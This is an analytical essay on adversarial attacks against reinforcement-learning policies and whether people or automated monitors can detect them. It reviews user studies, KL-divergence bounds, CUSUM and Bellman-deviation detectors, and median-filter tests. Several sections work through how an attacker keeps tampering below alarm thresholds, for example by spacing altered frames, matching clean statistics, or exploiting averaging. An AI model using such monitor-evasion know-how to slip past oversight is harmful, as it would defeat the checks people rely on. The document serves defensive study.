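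For each system, the students first watched an introductory video without an attack. They then watched 18 Pendulum clips of 100 frames each and 24 CartPole clips of 10 frames each, at their own pace and in random order within each group. For each clip, they said whether the system was the same as the one in the introductory video. Franzmeyer and colleagues worded the question this way to avoid suggesting an attack, and counted "not the same" as a sign of suspicion.

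The students saw six clips of each kind for each system. Besides clean clips, there were clips of two conventional attacks. In SA-MDP, a second policy learns to choose false observations that lower the victim's reward. MNP searches for small changes to the observation that make the victim choose badly, and Franzmeyer and colleagues could use it only in CartPole. The remaining clips showed their own *illusory attack*, which also lowers the reward but is penalized for observations that don't follow from the previous one under the system's physics.

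| Clips | Pendulum: judged suspicious | CartPole: judged suspicious | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| SA-MDP attack | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| MNP attack | not tested | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |

The students found the conventional attacks suspicious far more often than the clean clips, and both differences were statistically significant. They were no more suspicious of the illusory attacks than of the clean clips. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that people can't detect illusory attacks from short clips of these systems.

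Ten people are enough to establish a difference as large as the one between 34% and 81%. They are not enough to show that two rates are equal. The percentages in the table fit 54 judgments for each system and kind of clip, which is six clips judged by nine people, so one person's answers may be missing. If all judgments are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between illusory and clean clips runs from about 14 percentage points less suspicion to 11 points more. For Pendulum alone, where the clips were longer, it runs from 12 points less to 23 points more. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so these intervals are only rough. (The standard deviations that Franzmeyer and colleagues print are no help, because each is about one third of the percentage next to it.)

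The students also found about a third of the clean clips suspicious. Someone who raised false alarms at that rate couldn't supervise a real system for long, though an experienced operator would presumably know the normal motion better than a student who has watched one video.

None of these attacks was restrictive. They altered the numbers that describe the system, such as the angle of the pole, at every step, and involved no pixels. We therefore can't conclude from the experiment whether people would notice one altered pixel in six frames. The results do suggest that people look for motion that makes no sense. A viewer judging motion might miss a one-pixel attack because everything else in the image moves as before, but might also notice it because a dot that appears from nowhere and vanishes makes no physical sense either.

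### Watching for hours

The students in this experiment spent about 15 minutes on it and had to answer a question about every clip, but an operator might watch for years without seeing an attack. According to *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, a car that controls its own speed and lane position turns the driver into a supervisor, who has to monitor the car and take over when necessary.

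Norman Mackworth's research on radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s established that people get worse at spotting rare targets the longer they watch, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, notes that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes and that it is more likely when targets are rare and the task is undemanding. Both conditions apply to a person watching a policy that almost always works. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, on air traffic controllers, cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

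Some researchers doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, describes Hancock's argument that the decline comes from the artificial tasks experimenters impose. The review cites evidence against this argument from studies in which drivers of automated cars, in realistic conditions, became worse at detecting critical events over time.

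A 15% decline in the rate at which people notice altered frames would not make an attack practically imperceptible. Suppose an operator who is looking at the policy's input notices an altered frame one time in five, and each frame is a separate chance. An operator who never looks away then has a 74% chance of noticing at least one of six altered frames. Cutting the rate of noticing by 15% lowers this to 67%. Even without that cut, the chance is only 11% if the operator looks at the screen a tenth of the time.

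The numbers are invented, but they show why looking away matters more than getting tired. Supervisors also tend to look away. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* reports that drivers in this state are likely to stop monitoring the road and turn to other tasks. Trust probably makes this worse, since a driver whose car has steered correctly for months has little reason to keep checking it. An operator who has had many false alarms may also ignore a real one.

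### Noticing the mistake instead

A person can see the agent's wrong action more easily than the changed pixel that caused it. In Breakout, the paddle moves away from the ball, which anyone following the ball can see is wrong. In a car, the steering wheel turns the wrong way or the car crosses a line. These events last longer than 67 milliseconds and are visible on any display or through the windscreen, and supervisors already watch for them. Someone who knew that the DQN policy usually scored 224 would also notice a score of 13.7, even without watching the game.

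Noticing the mistake helps only if there is still time to correct it, such as when a car drifts slowly. A doctor reviewing a recommended dose can compare it with the patient's condition even without seeing the altered image.

Recognising an attack is harder than recognising a mistake. Policies also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, and an operator who sees one may find it more familiar to blame glare, a dirty lens, a software fault or a situation missing from the training data. Even an operator who saw the altered pixel might not suspect an attack. Veerabadran and colleagues observe that people tend to treat adversarial perturbations as noise, if they notice them at all. A single white dot also looks a lot like a faulty pixel in the camera.

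Investigators would have a better chance of noticing the attack afterwards if the system had saved the exact images that the policy received. They could enlarge each frame and compare it with the ones before and after it. This could help them rule out a faulty camera pixel, which normally stays in the same place, whereas an attacker's pixel can move or disappear. If the system had saved only the operator's video and the attacker had altered only the policy's copy, the recording would show a normal scene and a bad decision, and investigators would probably blame the policy.

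## Does changing less leave less evidence for a monitor?

A monitor checks every frame while it runs, but it can miss an altered frame if the tampered data look too much like clean data. Changing fewer values doesn't guarantee that resemblance. A monitor can detect an attack from one stray pixel, yet fail to detect one that replaces every value in every frame.

### Two explanations for the same data

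Statisticians treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Under the first, $H_0$, the data are clean. Under the second, $H_1$, an attacker has altered them. The *log-likelihood ratio* compares how probable the data $q$ are under each:

$$\Lambda(q)=\ln\frac{P_{\text{attack}}(q)}{P_{\text{clean}}(q)}$$

A positive log-likelihood ratio is evidence of an attack. Suppose a pattern appears in 2% of attacked frames and 0.1% of clean ones. The pattern is 20 times as probable under attack, so a frame that contains it has a log-likelihood ratio of $\ln 20$, or about 3. A frame without the pattern has a value of about −0.02, which is very weak evidence that the frame is clean.

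A monitor can keep a running sum of the log-likelihood ratios of successive frames, provided that the probabilities in each ratio take the earlier frames into account. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, raising an alarm when this sum passes a threshold gives the highest possible detection rate for a given false-positive rate.

Nobody can run this test exactly on a real system, because it needs the probability of every possible observation under attack, which depends on what the attacker does. But it sets an upper limit on how well any monitor can do with the same data, so if the ideal test can't tell attacked data from clean data, no monitor can.

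### How much evidence an alarm needs

The KL divergence measures how much the ideal test has to work with. It is the average, over clean data, of $\ln(P_{\text{clean}}/P_{\text{attack}})$, and it is zero only when attacked and clean data have the same distribution. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a standard bound that links it to the error rates of any monitor. Let $\alpha$ be the false-positive rate and $\beta$ the share of attacks that the monitor misses. Then

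$$d(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{attack}})$$

Suppose an engineer wants to detect 90% of attacks and accepts false alarms in 3% of clean episodes. With $\alpha=0.03$ and $\beta=0.10$, the left side is

$$0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.90}+0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.10}\approx-0.10+2.20=2.10$$

So the attack has to leave at least 2.1 nats of evidence over the episode. An attack that alters all 535 frames of a Breakout game needs to leave an average of only 0.004 nats per frame, but one that alters six frames has to average 0.35 nats per altered frame, about 89 times as much.

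The 2019 claim is partly right. If the change to each altered frame stays the same, altering six frames instead of 535 leaves about a ninetieth of the evidence. This helps the attacker only if the remaining evidence is too little for the monitor to detect the attack, which depends on how unusual each altered frame is.

The bound is also a minimum, so a real test may need more evidence. Suppose the monitor reduces each frame to one suspicion score. Clean scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and tampering raises the score by $m$ on average. Each tampered frame supplies $m^2/2$ nats of evidence, and the best test needs about 5 nats in total to detect 90% of attacks with a 3% false alarm rate. The average rise must therefore be 1.3 standard deviations if six frames are tampered with, or 0.14 if 535 are.

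### One loud pixel or thousands of faint ones

The same arithmetic works for pixels. Suppose a monitor predicts the brightness of each pixel in the next frame, and its errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attacker adds $\delta_i$ to pixel $i$, the evidence in that frame is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\delta_i^2$$

The formula adds up the squares of the changes, so one large change can count as much as thousands of small ones. It does not include the number of changed pixels (L0) or the largest change (L-infinity).

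For a monitor that sums the squared changes in pixel values, a one-pixel change can be easier to detect than a small change to every pixel. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a sum of $255^2$, or about 65,000. Changing all 7,056 pixels of an Atari frame by 2.55 levels, the limit that Tekgul and colleagues set for their dense attack, gives about 46,000.

With prediction errors of 5 levels, the white pixel supplies about 1,300 nats per frame, far more than the 0.35 needed. But one of the attacks by Liu and colleagues on photographs changed a single pixel by just 2 levels. A change of that size would supply only 0.08 nats per frame, or about 0.5 nats over six frames. By the bound, a monitor with these prediction errors couldn't reach 90% detection of such a change at 3% false positives.

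The calculation so far assumes that the monitor knows which pixel and frames to check, but a real monitor has to search for them. A game of 535 frames has nearly 3.8 million pixel values, and any of them could trigger a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 3% of games, the monitor has to ignore all but the most extreme prediction errors. The attacker's pixel then has to differ from the prediction by a little over five standard deviations, instead of 1.3, for the monitor to detect it.

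| Typical prediction error | Change needed if the monitor checks the right pixel in the right frames | Change needed if it has to search the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 levels (still, simple scene) | about 6 levels | about 26 levels |
| 50 levels (busy, moving scene) | about 65 levels | about 260 levels, more than the 255 that exist |

These rough figures are for one altered pixel in each of six frames. They probably overstate the monitor's performance, because real prediction errors cluster along moving edges and very large ones are more common than a normal distribution implies. But the table shows that detection depends heavily on the scene. Searching everything makes the monitor about four times less sensitive, which hardly matters for a white pixel on a plain background but can hide the same pixel in a busy street.

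Atari games are close to the easiest case for a monitor. The software that draws the screen adds no camera noise, so a patch of empty background has exactly the same brightness in every clean frame. If a pixel there changes by even one level, that frame has zero probability under the clean distribution and the log-likelihood ratio is infinite. Qu and colleagues' search did not penalize frames that the game could never produce, so a monitor with a good enough model of the game should easily detect many of the frames they altered, however few there are.

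### Adding up evidence when the start is unknown

Summing the evidence over a whole episode delays the alarm until the end. It also dilutes a short attack with hundreds of clean frames. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, deals with both problems by going back to zero whenever the evidence favours clean data. If $x_t$ is the suspicion score at frame $t$, the test keeps a total

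$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+x_t-k)$$

and raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The *slack*, $k$, is an amount that the test subtracts at every frame so that ordinary scores don't build up. If clean scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the designer expects an attack to raise them by 1, the log-likelihood ratio of a score is exactly $x-0.5$. A slack of 0.5 therefore makes CUSUM a running sum of log-likelihood ratios that can't fall below zero.

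Take a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, and suppose for simplicity that every clean frame scores 0.

| Scores in the tampered frames | Highest total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3, once every ten frames | 2.5 | never |
| 3, in two consecutive frames | 5.0 | no |
| 3, in three consecutive frames | 7.5 | at the third frame |
| 6, in one frame | 5.5 | at once |

In the first row, each spike raises the total to 2.5, and the next five clean frames bring it back to zero. The attacker could alter a tenth of all frames indefinitely without triggering an alarm. If the spikes come slightly closer together, at one every five frames, each peak is 0.5 higher than the last, and the sixth reaches exactly 5. A seventh would trigger the alarm, but an attacker who needs only six frames can stop before then.

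Other tests would easily catch the attacker in the first row. For example, 53 spikes of 3 raise the average score over 535 frames to about 0.3. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 1, their average over 535 frames should stay within about 0.04 of zero most of the time, so an average of 0.3 is abnormal.

An average is poor at detecting six spikes of 3, though, because they raise it by only 0.03. Counting the scores above 2.5 works better. In a game of 535 clean frames, about three scores exceed 2.5 by chance, and eight or more do so in only 2% of games. Six tampered frames that each score 3 would bring the count to eight or more in about 84% of games, wherever in the game they fall. Whether a monitor detects rare tampering therefore depends on the test it uses, and counting high scores can fairly easily detect an attack that CUSUM misses.

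Lowering the CUSUM threshold would catch more of these patterns, but at 5 it is already low. With normally distributed clean scores, it gives a false alarm about once every 940 frames, or about once a minute at 15 decisions a second. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, choose the threshold $h$ so that $2me^{-h}=\delta$, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over $m$ samples to $\delta$. For a 3% chance over 535 frames, $h$ is about 10.5. An alarm would then require five consecutive scores of 3, or a single score of 11. The rule is meant for very small false-alarm rates and is probably stricter than necessary here, but the threshold still has to be higher than 5.

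### Why a size limit doesn't hide an attack

Most research on attacks against learned policies limits the size of the change and treats that limit as a proxy for stealth. Russo and Proutiere argue that a size limit doesn't make an attack hard to detect. Detectability depends on which test the defender uses, and a size limit ignores how the system normally moves from one state to the next, so it can allow a small change that is physically impossible and rule out a large one that is ordinary. They add that a size limit makes most sense when the defender has a clean reference signal for comparison, which defenders often lack.

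Their own attacker changes actions instead of observations. It replaces the policy's chosen action with another on the *control channel*, the link that carries commands from the policy to the machine. The defender sees the true state and the action that the policy intended, but not the action that the machine carried out. It must therefore infer the attack from what happens next, such as a car going right after the policy ordered a left turn.

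Russo and Proutiere measure detectability by the *information rate*, $I$, the average KL divergence per step between the next state that the attacked system produces and the one that the intended action should have produced. The information rate sets a limit on speed. Suppose the defender accepts one false alarm every $\bar T$ steps on average. When $\bar T$ is large, no test can have a worst-case average delay much below

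$$\frac{\ln \bar T}{I}$$

and CUSUM comes close to this limit. For example, one false alarm a day at 15 decisions a second means a $\bar T$ of about 1.3 million, and $\ln\bar T\approx14$. An attack that raises every score by one standard deviation supplies 0.5 nats per step, so the best delay is about 28 steps, or just under two seconds. An attack that supplies 0.01 nats per step can run for about a minute and a half.

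This theory assumes that an attack continues once it has started, but a restrictive attack may be over in six frames. Roughly speaking, those six frames would have to supply all 14 nats, or about 2.3 each. That is far more than the 0.35 in the earlier example, mainly because one false alarm a day is a much stricter standard than one in every 33 games. A long-running monitor needs stronger evidence than a test of a single episode, so short attacks are harder for it to detect.

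Russo and Proutiere compared a size limit with an information limit by simulating a business deciding how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. One attacker could change each order by at most three units, while another could change orders by any amount but had to keep an estimate of the information rate below 0.21 nats per step. The two did similar damage, but CUSUM took about three times as long to detect the attacker with the information limit.

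The attacker with the information limit also chose changes partly at random. When Russo and Proutiere tried an attacker who followed a fixed rule and was penalized for being detectable, the information rate was either about 0.56 nats per step or zero. They also prove that randomness helps the attacker in a class of simple linear systems with normally distributed noise. Noise in the system helps hide the attack, and an attacker who imitates that noise can hide it better.

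The CUSUM detector in this experiment calculated the log-likelihood ratio using the attacker's actual strategy, which a real defender would have to guess. Russo and Proutiere also ran a *generalised likelihood ratio* test, which considers many possible attacks and uses the one that best fits the recent data. The attack with the information limit was again the hardest to detect.

They give a theoretical reason for preferring detection to tougher policies. It is a limit on how much return an attack on actions can destroy:

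$$\frac{2\gamma R^\star}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times D$$

Here $R^\star$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $D$, between 0 and 1, is the most that swapping one action for another can change the next state's probabilities. The policy doesn't appear in the formula, which Russo and Proutiere take as a sign that a robust policy may not always exist. This argument is weak because the limit is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the first factor is 19,800, but the return can never exceed 100, so the limit is informative only if $D$ is less than about 0.005.

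### What it costs to leave no evidence

Franzmeyer and colleagues apply the same idea to observations. Their measure of detectability is the KL divergence between whole episodes as the victim experiences them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,\rho_{\text{attack}})\le\epsilon$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability distribution over complete sequences of observations and actions. An *ε-illusory attack* lowers the victim's return as much as possible while keeping the divergence at or below $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is below 2.1 nats, no monitor that examines one episode at a time can detect 90% of attacked episodes at a 3% false-positive rate. Evidence accumulates over repeated attacks unless the attacker can reduce the divergence to zero. At 0.1 nats per episode, the defender would need at least 21 episodes to reach the same rates.

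A *perfect* illusory attack does reach zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues explain it with a task that lasts one step. The system starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and chooses between two actions, one of which is right for A and the other for B. Suppose the right action earns 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B, and the wrong action earns nothing. (These rewards reproduce the three average returns that Franzmeyer and colleagues give.)

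| | Victim observes A | Victim observes B | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time | 1 |
| Attacker always shows the wrong state | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time | 0 |
| Perfect illusory attack | 1/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time | 1/6 |

An attacker who always lies reduces the return to zero but swaps how often the victim sees each state. The divergence is $\tfrac13\ln2$, or 0.23 nats per round. Franzmeyer and colleagues report about 0.11 from their numerical experiment, which doesn't match this calculation. The bound implies that a monitor would need at least ten rounds to reach 90% detection at 3% false positives, and one that counts A's and B's would need about twenty.

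The perfect illusory attacker shows B whenever the state is A, and shows A in half of the rounds when the state is B. The victim then sees A in a third of the rounds, as it would without an attack, so no test of the observations can detect the attack, however many rounds it covers. But the attacker has to show the true state in the other half of the B rounds. The victim earns 1/2 in each of those, or 1/6 per round on average, which reduces the damage by the same amount.

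The trick works only because the starting state is random. If the system always started in B, showing A even once would reveal the attack. To leave no evidence, an attacker must show false observations that could have occurred by chance.

### What an automated detector found

Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested an automated detector on four simulated control tasks: Pendulum and CartPole, which they also used for the clips in their study with students, Hopper, a one-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. The detector, which Haider and colleagues published in 2023, learns from clean episodes how observations normally follow one another and gives every step an anomaly score. A CUSUM test adds up the scores and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, which happens in about 3% of clean episodes.

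The table shows the share of episodes that raised an alarm, with the victim's average return in brackets. SA-MDP is the conventional attack from the study with students. The column headings give the largest change allowed at each step, as a percentage of the largest normal observation.

| Task | Clean | SA-MDP, 5% | SA-MDP, 20% | ε-illusory, 20% | Perfect illusory, no practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
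| Pendulum | 3.2% (−189) | 76.3% (−797) | 100% (−1,387) | 3.6% (−980) | 3.0% (−1,205) |
| CartPole | 3.2% (500) | 80.5% (9.4) | 100% (9.3) | 3.7% (11.0) | 3.1% (30.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% (2,595) | 100% (−1,571) | 100% (−1,644) | 0% (−241) | 2.9% (5.9) |
| Hopper | 2.8% (958) | 87.4% (144) | 95.6% (−762) | 1.6% (−261) | 3.1% (679) |

The attack with the largest changes, the perfect illusory attack, raised no more alarms than clean episodes did. In Pendulum, the attacker first shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting position. The attacker then feeds the victim's actions into a simulation of the pendulum that starts from the mirror image, and shows the victim the result. Everything the victim observes is false, but it exactly matches how a real pendulum would move. Since left and right starting positions are equally likely, the first observation isn't suspicious either.

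The SA-MDP attack with the 5% limit raised an alarm in at least three quarters of episodes in every task. A small change can be easy to detect even when it does little harm. With the same limit, the MNP attack on CartPole reduced the return only from 500 to 485, but the detector flagged 86.9% of the attacked episodes.

Hiding the attack reduced its damage by very different amounts across tests. With a 20% limit, the ε-illusory attack did about two thirds as much damage as SA-MDP in Pendulum and HalfCheetah, slightly more than two thirds in Hopper, and almost exactly as much in CartPole. The perfect version did only about a sixth as much damage in Hopper. It can't control the false observations after the first one, and the victim's responses to them may happen to suit the real robot as well.

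The comparison somewhat favors the ε-illusory attack, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted it to this detector's sensitivity in each task, while nobody had designed SA-MDP or MNP to avoid the detector. The results therefore show that an adaptive attacker can beat this detector, but not that an ε-illusory attack would beat another one. In HalfCheetah, the attack may even have raised too few alarms, since none of the attacked episodes raised one, while about 3% of clean episodes do. A hundred clean episodes would pass without a false alarm only about 4% of the time, so a defender who kept long records could become suspicious of the lack of alarms.

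The attacker in these experiments also had an accurate model of the system's physics and could replace all of the numbers that describe it. Doing the same to a car's camera would mean generating a convincing false street in real time, one that responds to the steering. The attacker in the 2019 study lacked the means to do that and could change too few pixels. Ten altered pixels can't consistently depict a different scene. The rest of the frame still follows from the previous one, so the altered pixels don't fit unless they happen to pass for a ball or a speck of noise.

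### Averaging over a long time

The monitors described so far need a model of how clean observations follow one another. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) proposes a detection method that needs no such model. It uses a table or network $\hat Q(s,a)$, which many trained agents already have, to estimate the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the attack it considers, the attacker first learns a model of the system by eavesdropping. The attacker later intercepts the sensor signal, feeds the agent false states that follow the learned model, and steers the real system towards disaster.

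The method is called *Bellman deviation detection*, after an equation that correct estimates of return satisfy: the return expected now should equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted return expected afterwards. At each step the monitor calculates the mismatch

$$d=\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state that the agent observes, and $\hat V(s')$ is the highest estimate for any action in that state. It then averages $d$ separately for each combination of state and action. If any average is too far from zero, it raises an alarm.

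"Too far" depends on how good the estimates are. If $\hat Q$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the averages in clean operation settle within $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ of zero, and that is the alarm threshold. Under attack, the averages also shift because the attacker's model of the system is slightly wrong. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest such shift, over all combinations of state and action, the *minimum value drift*, $\Phi_{\min}$. They prove that the method detects the attack without false alarms, with a probability that approaches 1 as the observation time grows, if

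$$\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$$

To detect the attack, the agent needs a more accurate model of its environment than the attacker has. The longer the attacker eavesdrops, the smaller the drift becomes, and Rani and Franceschetti show that the agent's training time has to grow in proportion to the eavesdropping time. They simulated a random walk with 11 positions, running 1,000 trials for each combination of training times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was close to a straight line, as they had predicted.

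They also consider an attacker who switches on and off. If the attacker is active for a share $\nu$ of the time in the long run, the average shift shrinks by the same factor, and the condition becomes

$$\nu\,\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$$

Rani and Franceschetti conclude that their method still detects an attacker who tries to hide through sporadic activity. That conclusion doesn't help much when the attacker alters only six frames in a game of 535. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, every return lies between 0 and 10. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the drift has to exceed 0.38 against a constant attack. If the attacker alters six frames in every game, $\nu$ is about 1.1% and the drift has to exceed 34, which is impossible with returns in that range. The condition could hold only if the agent's estimates were accurate to within about 0.03.

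The theorem gives no guarantee for a single short attack, however blatant the tampering. Because $\nu$ is a share of all future time, an attack that alters six frames and then stops has a $\nu$ of zero, and no drift is large enough to meet the theorem's condition.

Suppose the agent expects a return of 10, receives a reward of 1, and should reach a state worth 10. The mismatch is $10-1-0.9\times10=0$. If an altered frame makes the next state appear to be worth 4, the mismatch is 5.4, far above the alarm threshold of 0.19. But if this happens on only one visit in 89, the average mismatch is 0.06, and the monitor raises no alarm.

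Two other features of the method also help restrictive attacks. First, it discards combinations of state and action that the agent has rarely visited, because their averages aren't reliable yet, and these may well include the decisive moments that an attacker would choose. With camera images, almost no observation repeats exactly, so applying the method directly would discard nearly everything. Rani and Franceschetti leave an extension to neural networks and large state spaces for future work. Second, the guarantee depends on $\Phi_{\min}$, the smallest drift across all combinations, which is zero if the attacker leaves even one combination untouched. The guarantee then no longer applies, though the monitor might still catch the attacker because it raises an alarm based on the largest average.

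The system would also have to keep calculating a reward after training, which is easy when the reward is a car's forward speed but hard when it is a patient's survival.

An engineer could instead raise an alarm on any single large mismatch. In the example, 5.4 would stand out. This works if large mismatches are rare in clean operation, which is a stronger assumption than Rani and Franceschetti make. They allow for reward noise with infinite variance, where extreme values turn up regularly without any attack. Averaging removes that noise in the long run, but it also removes the trace of a six-frame attack.

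## Can a detector find the change in a single input?

When a detector judges each frame separately, hundreds of clean frames can't dilute the evidence of a six-frame attack. These detectors catch most of the attacks that researchers have tried on Atari policies when the attacker doesn't take the detector into account, but considerably fewer when the attacker does. There is less evidence about changes to only a few pixels, and most of it comes from image classifiers. The most impressive result comes from a test that can't judge an image on its own.

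### Smoothing the image and comparing the outputs

One way to look for tampering is to smooth the frame slightly and see whether the policy still chooses the same action. A *median filter* replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the 3 × 3 square around it. Suppose an attacker has brightened one pixel in a dark, plain area:

$$\begin{pmatrix}12&12&13\\12&240&12\\13&12&12\end{pmatrix}$$

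The nine values in order are 12 (six times), 13 (twice) and 240. The middle value is 12, so the filter turns the bright pixel back into background. It doesn't brighten the neighbouring pixels, because 240 is never the middle value in their squares either. An ordinary average would do worse, since it would spread the bright pixel over all nine positions as a grey patch of about 38.

The detector then works in four steps.

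1. It runs the policy on the frame as received.
2. It runs the policy again on the filtered copy.
3. It measures how much the action probabilities differ.
4. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold that clean frames rarely exceed.

Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 45% to "left", 35% to "right" and 20% to all other actions on the altered frame, and 20%, 70% and 10% on the filtered one. The absolute differences add up to 0.70, out of a maximum of 2. If the total for a clean frame is usually below 0.1, the difference for this frame is unusually large.

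The test works almost regardless of how much a pixel's value changes. The filter removes even an isolated pixel that differs from its surroundings by only 2 levels, and if the policy's choice depended on that pixel, the outputs will differ. The test also ignores altered pixels that don't affect the policy. But a 3 × 3 median removes a change only if it fills fewer than five of the window's nine pixels, so a sticker several pixels wide survives, and a faint change to the whole image may survive in part.

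*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to protect large models that forecast electricity demand and similar series. Its detector, ILID, leaves out part of the input instead of smoothing it. In the simplest version, it splits the past readings into odd- and even-numbered ones, makes a forecast from each half and measures how similar the forecasts are. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker tunes the changes to the full series, so the changes lose their combined effect when half of them are missing.

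ILID sets its threshold from clean data alone. A defender who has 1,000 clean series and tolerates 1% false alarms sorts their similarity scores and puts the threshold just above the ten lowest. Ma and colleagues also describe fitting a normal distribution to the scores, but this is riskier because similarity can't exceed 1, which tends to make the distribution lopsided. ILID should suit very sparse tampering, since a single altered reading falls into only one of the two halves. But it needs a model that accepts inputs of different lengths, and an Atari policy accepts only 84 × 84 images.

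Other detectors add random noise to the image and measure how the output changes. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) tested one of these, which Roth and colleagues designed for image classifiers in 2019, on policies for seven Atari games. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean frames, it caught between 26% and 91% of frames altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same small amount. It caught only 0.4% to 12% of frames altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that still fools the policy. Neither attack is sparse, and noise doesn't erase an isolated pixel the way a median filter does, so we can't infer much about median filtering from these rates. They do show that a detector can work well against one attack and be almost useless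 against another on the same policies.

Research on one-pixel attacks has concentrated on whether they succeed. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies of such attacks on computer vision systems. The reviewers group the defences into restoring altered pixels, detecting anomalies, transforming the input and training more robust models. They consider the studies' methods uneven, and criticise the heavy use of very simple test images and the inconsistent measures. Their list of best-practice measures has no detection rate, only the attack's success rate, its number of queries or running time, the altered image's similarity to the original, and the shift in the model's confidence.

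### Specks that belong in the picture

Software can often find a single large change more easily than a person can. In the 3 × 3 example, the bright pixel differs from the median of its surroundings by 228 levels, while every other pixel differs by at most 1. A program, unlike a human operator, can make that comparison at all 7,056 positions in every frame the policy receives.

The comparison stops working when clean images also contain isolated bright or dark pixels. Raindrops in headlights, snow, glints on wet metal and sensor noise at night all produce them, and a faulty camera pixel produces one in every frame. Camera software often repairs known faults by filling in values from neighbouring pixels, but a detector needs the frames before and after to distinguish a new fault from an altered pixel.

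Small objects that the policy needs, such as the Breakout ball, are the hardest to handle. The ball is so small in the shrunken frame that a 3 × 3 median filter deletes it along with any attacker's pixel, so the policy's output changes sharply even on a clean frame. This happens most often when the ball is near the paddle, which is also when a well-timed attack occurs. A defender who raises the threshold to avoid these false alarms makes the detector least sensitive in the frames where an error loses a life.

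For the same reason, the defender can't skip detection and always give the policy the filtered image. The filter would remove the ball along with a one-pixel attack.

Morshed and colleagues note that each pixel carries more meaning in a low-resolution image. Higher resolution therefore helps, but only partly. For example, if a road camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees, a red traffic light 20 cm across and 200 metres away is less than two pixels wide, so a median filter would remove it.

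### Learning to recognise tampered inputs

Instead of choosing a filter, an engineer can train a program to distinguish clean inputs from tampered ones. The direct method is to attack many images, label them, and train a second network to separate them from clean images. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues say in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that such detectors are less robust to attacks they weren't trained on.

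They use an *anomaly detector* instead, which learns only from clean data and flags whatever looks unusual. Their policy drives a car on a simulated motorway. It reads the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chooses one of five actions, such as speeding up or changing lane. The detector examines the *activations*, the numbers that the policy's two hidden layers calculate from these readings to choose an action. The policy already calculates these numbers, so the detector adds little work.

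Pintor and colleagues trained eleven standard anomaly detectors on 500 clean steps, each from a different drive. They tested the detectors on 1,000 clean steps and on 1,000 steps from each of three attacks, which forced the car to brake, accelerate or keep changing lanes. They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attacked step gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Eight of the eleven detectors reached 1.00 on all three attacks, and the weakest scored 0.90 or 0.91.

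These scores are for the largest attacks in the study, which weren't sparse. The limit was 3.0 on the *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and every reading had to stay between 0 and 1. An attacker who uses the whole allowance has to change at least nine readings, so the scores are little evidence of how well the detector would catch attacks on one or two.

Pintor and colleagues also tested ending the drive whenever one of the best detectors raised an alarm, as if the car had pulled into the emergency lane. Far fewer drives ended in a crash. But they had set the threshold to flag 10% of clean steps, and a drive could last 40 steps. If false alarms occur independently, about 98% of clean drives that would have run the full 40 steps would end early. Stopping this often would make crashes rare even if the detector could not recognise an attack.

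Activations could still help a detector catch a few altered pixels. A pixel that changes the policy's action must also change the activations in at least the last layers, even if nobody could find that pixel in the image. However, the detector flags only unusual activations. If one pixel makes a Breakout policy behave as though the ball were on the left, the activations may resemble those from an ordinary frame where the ball is on the left.

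### Testing images in batches

The highest detection rates for sparse changes come from testing many images together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set known to be clean, and calculates two numbers from the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer.

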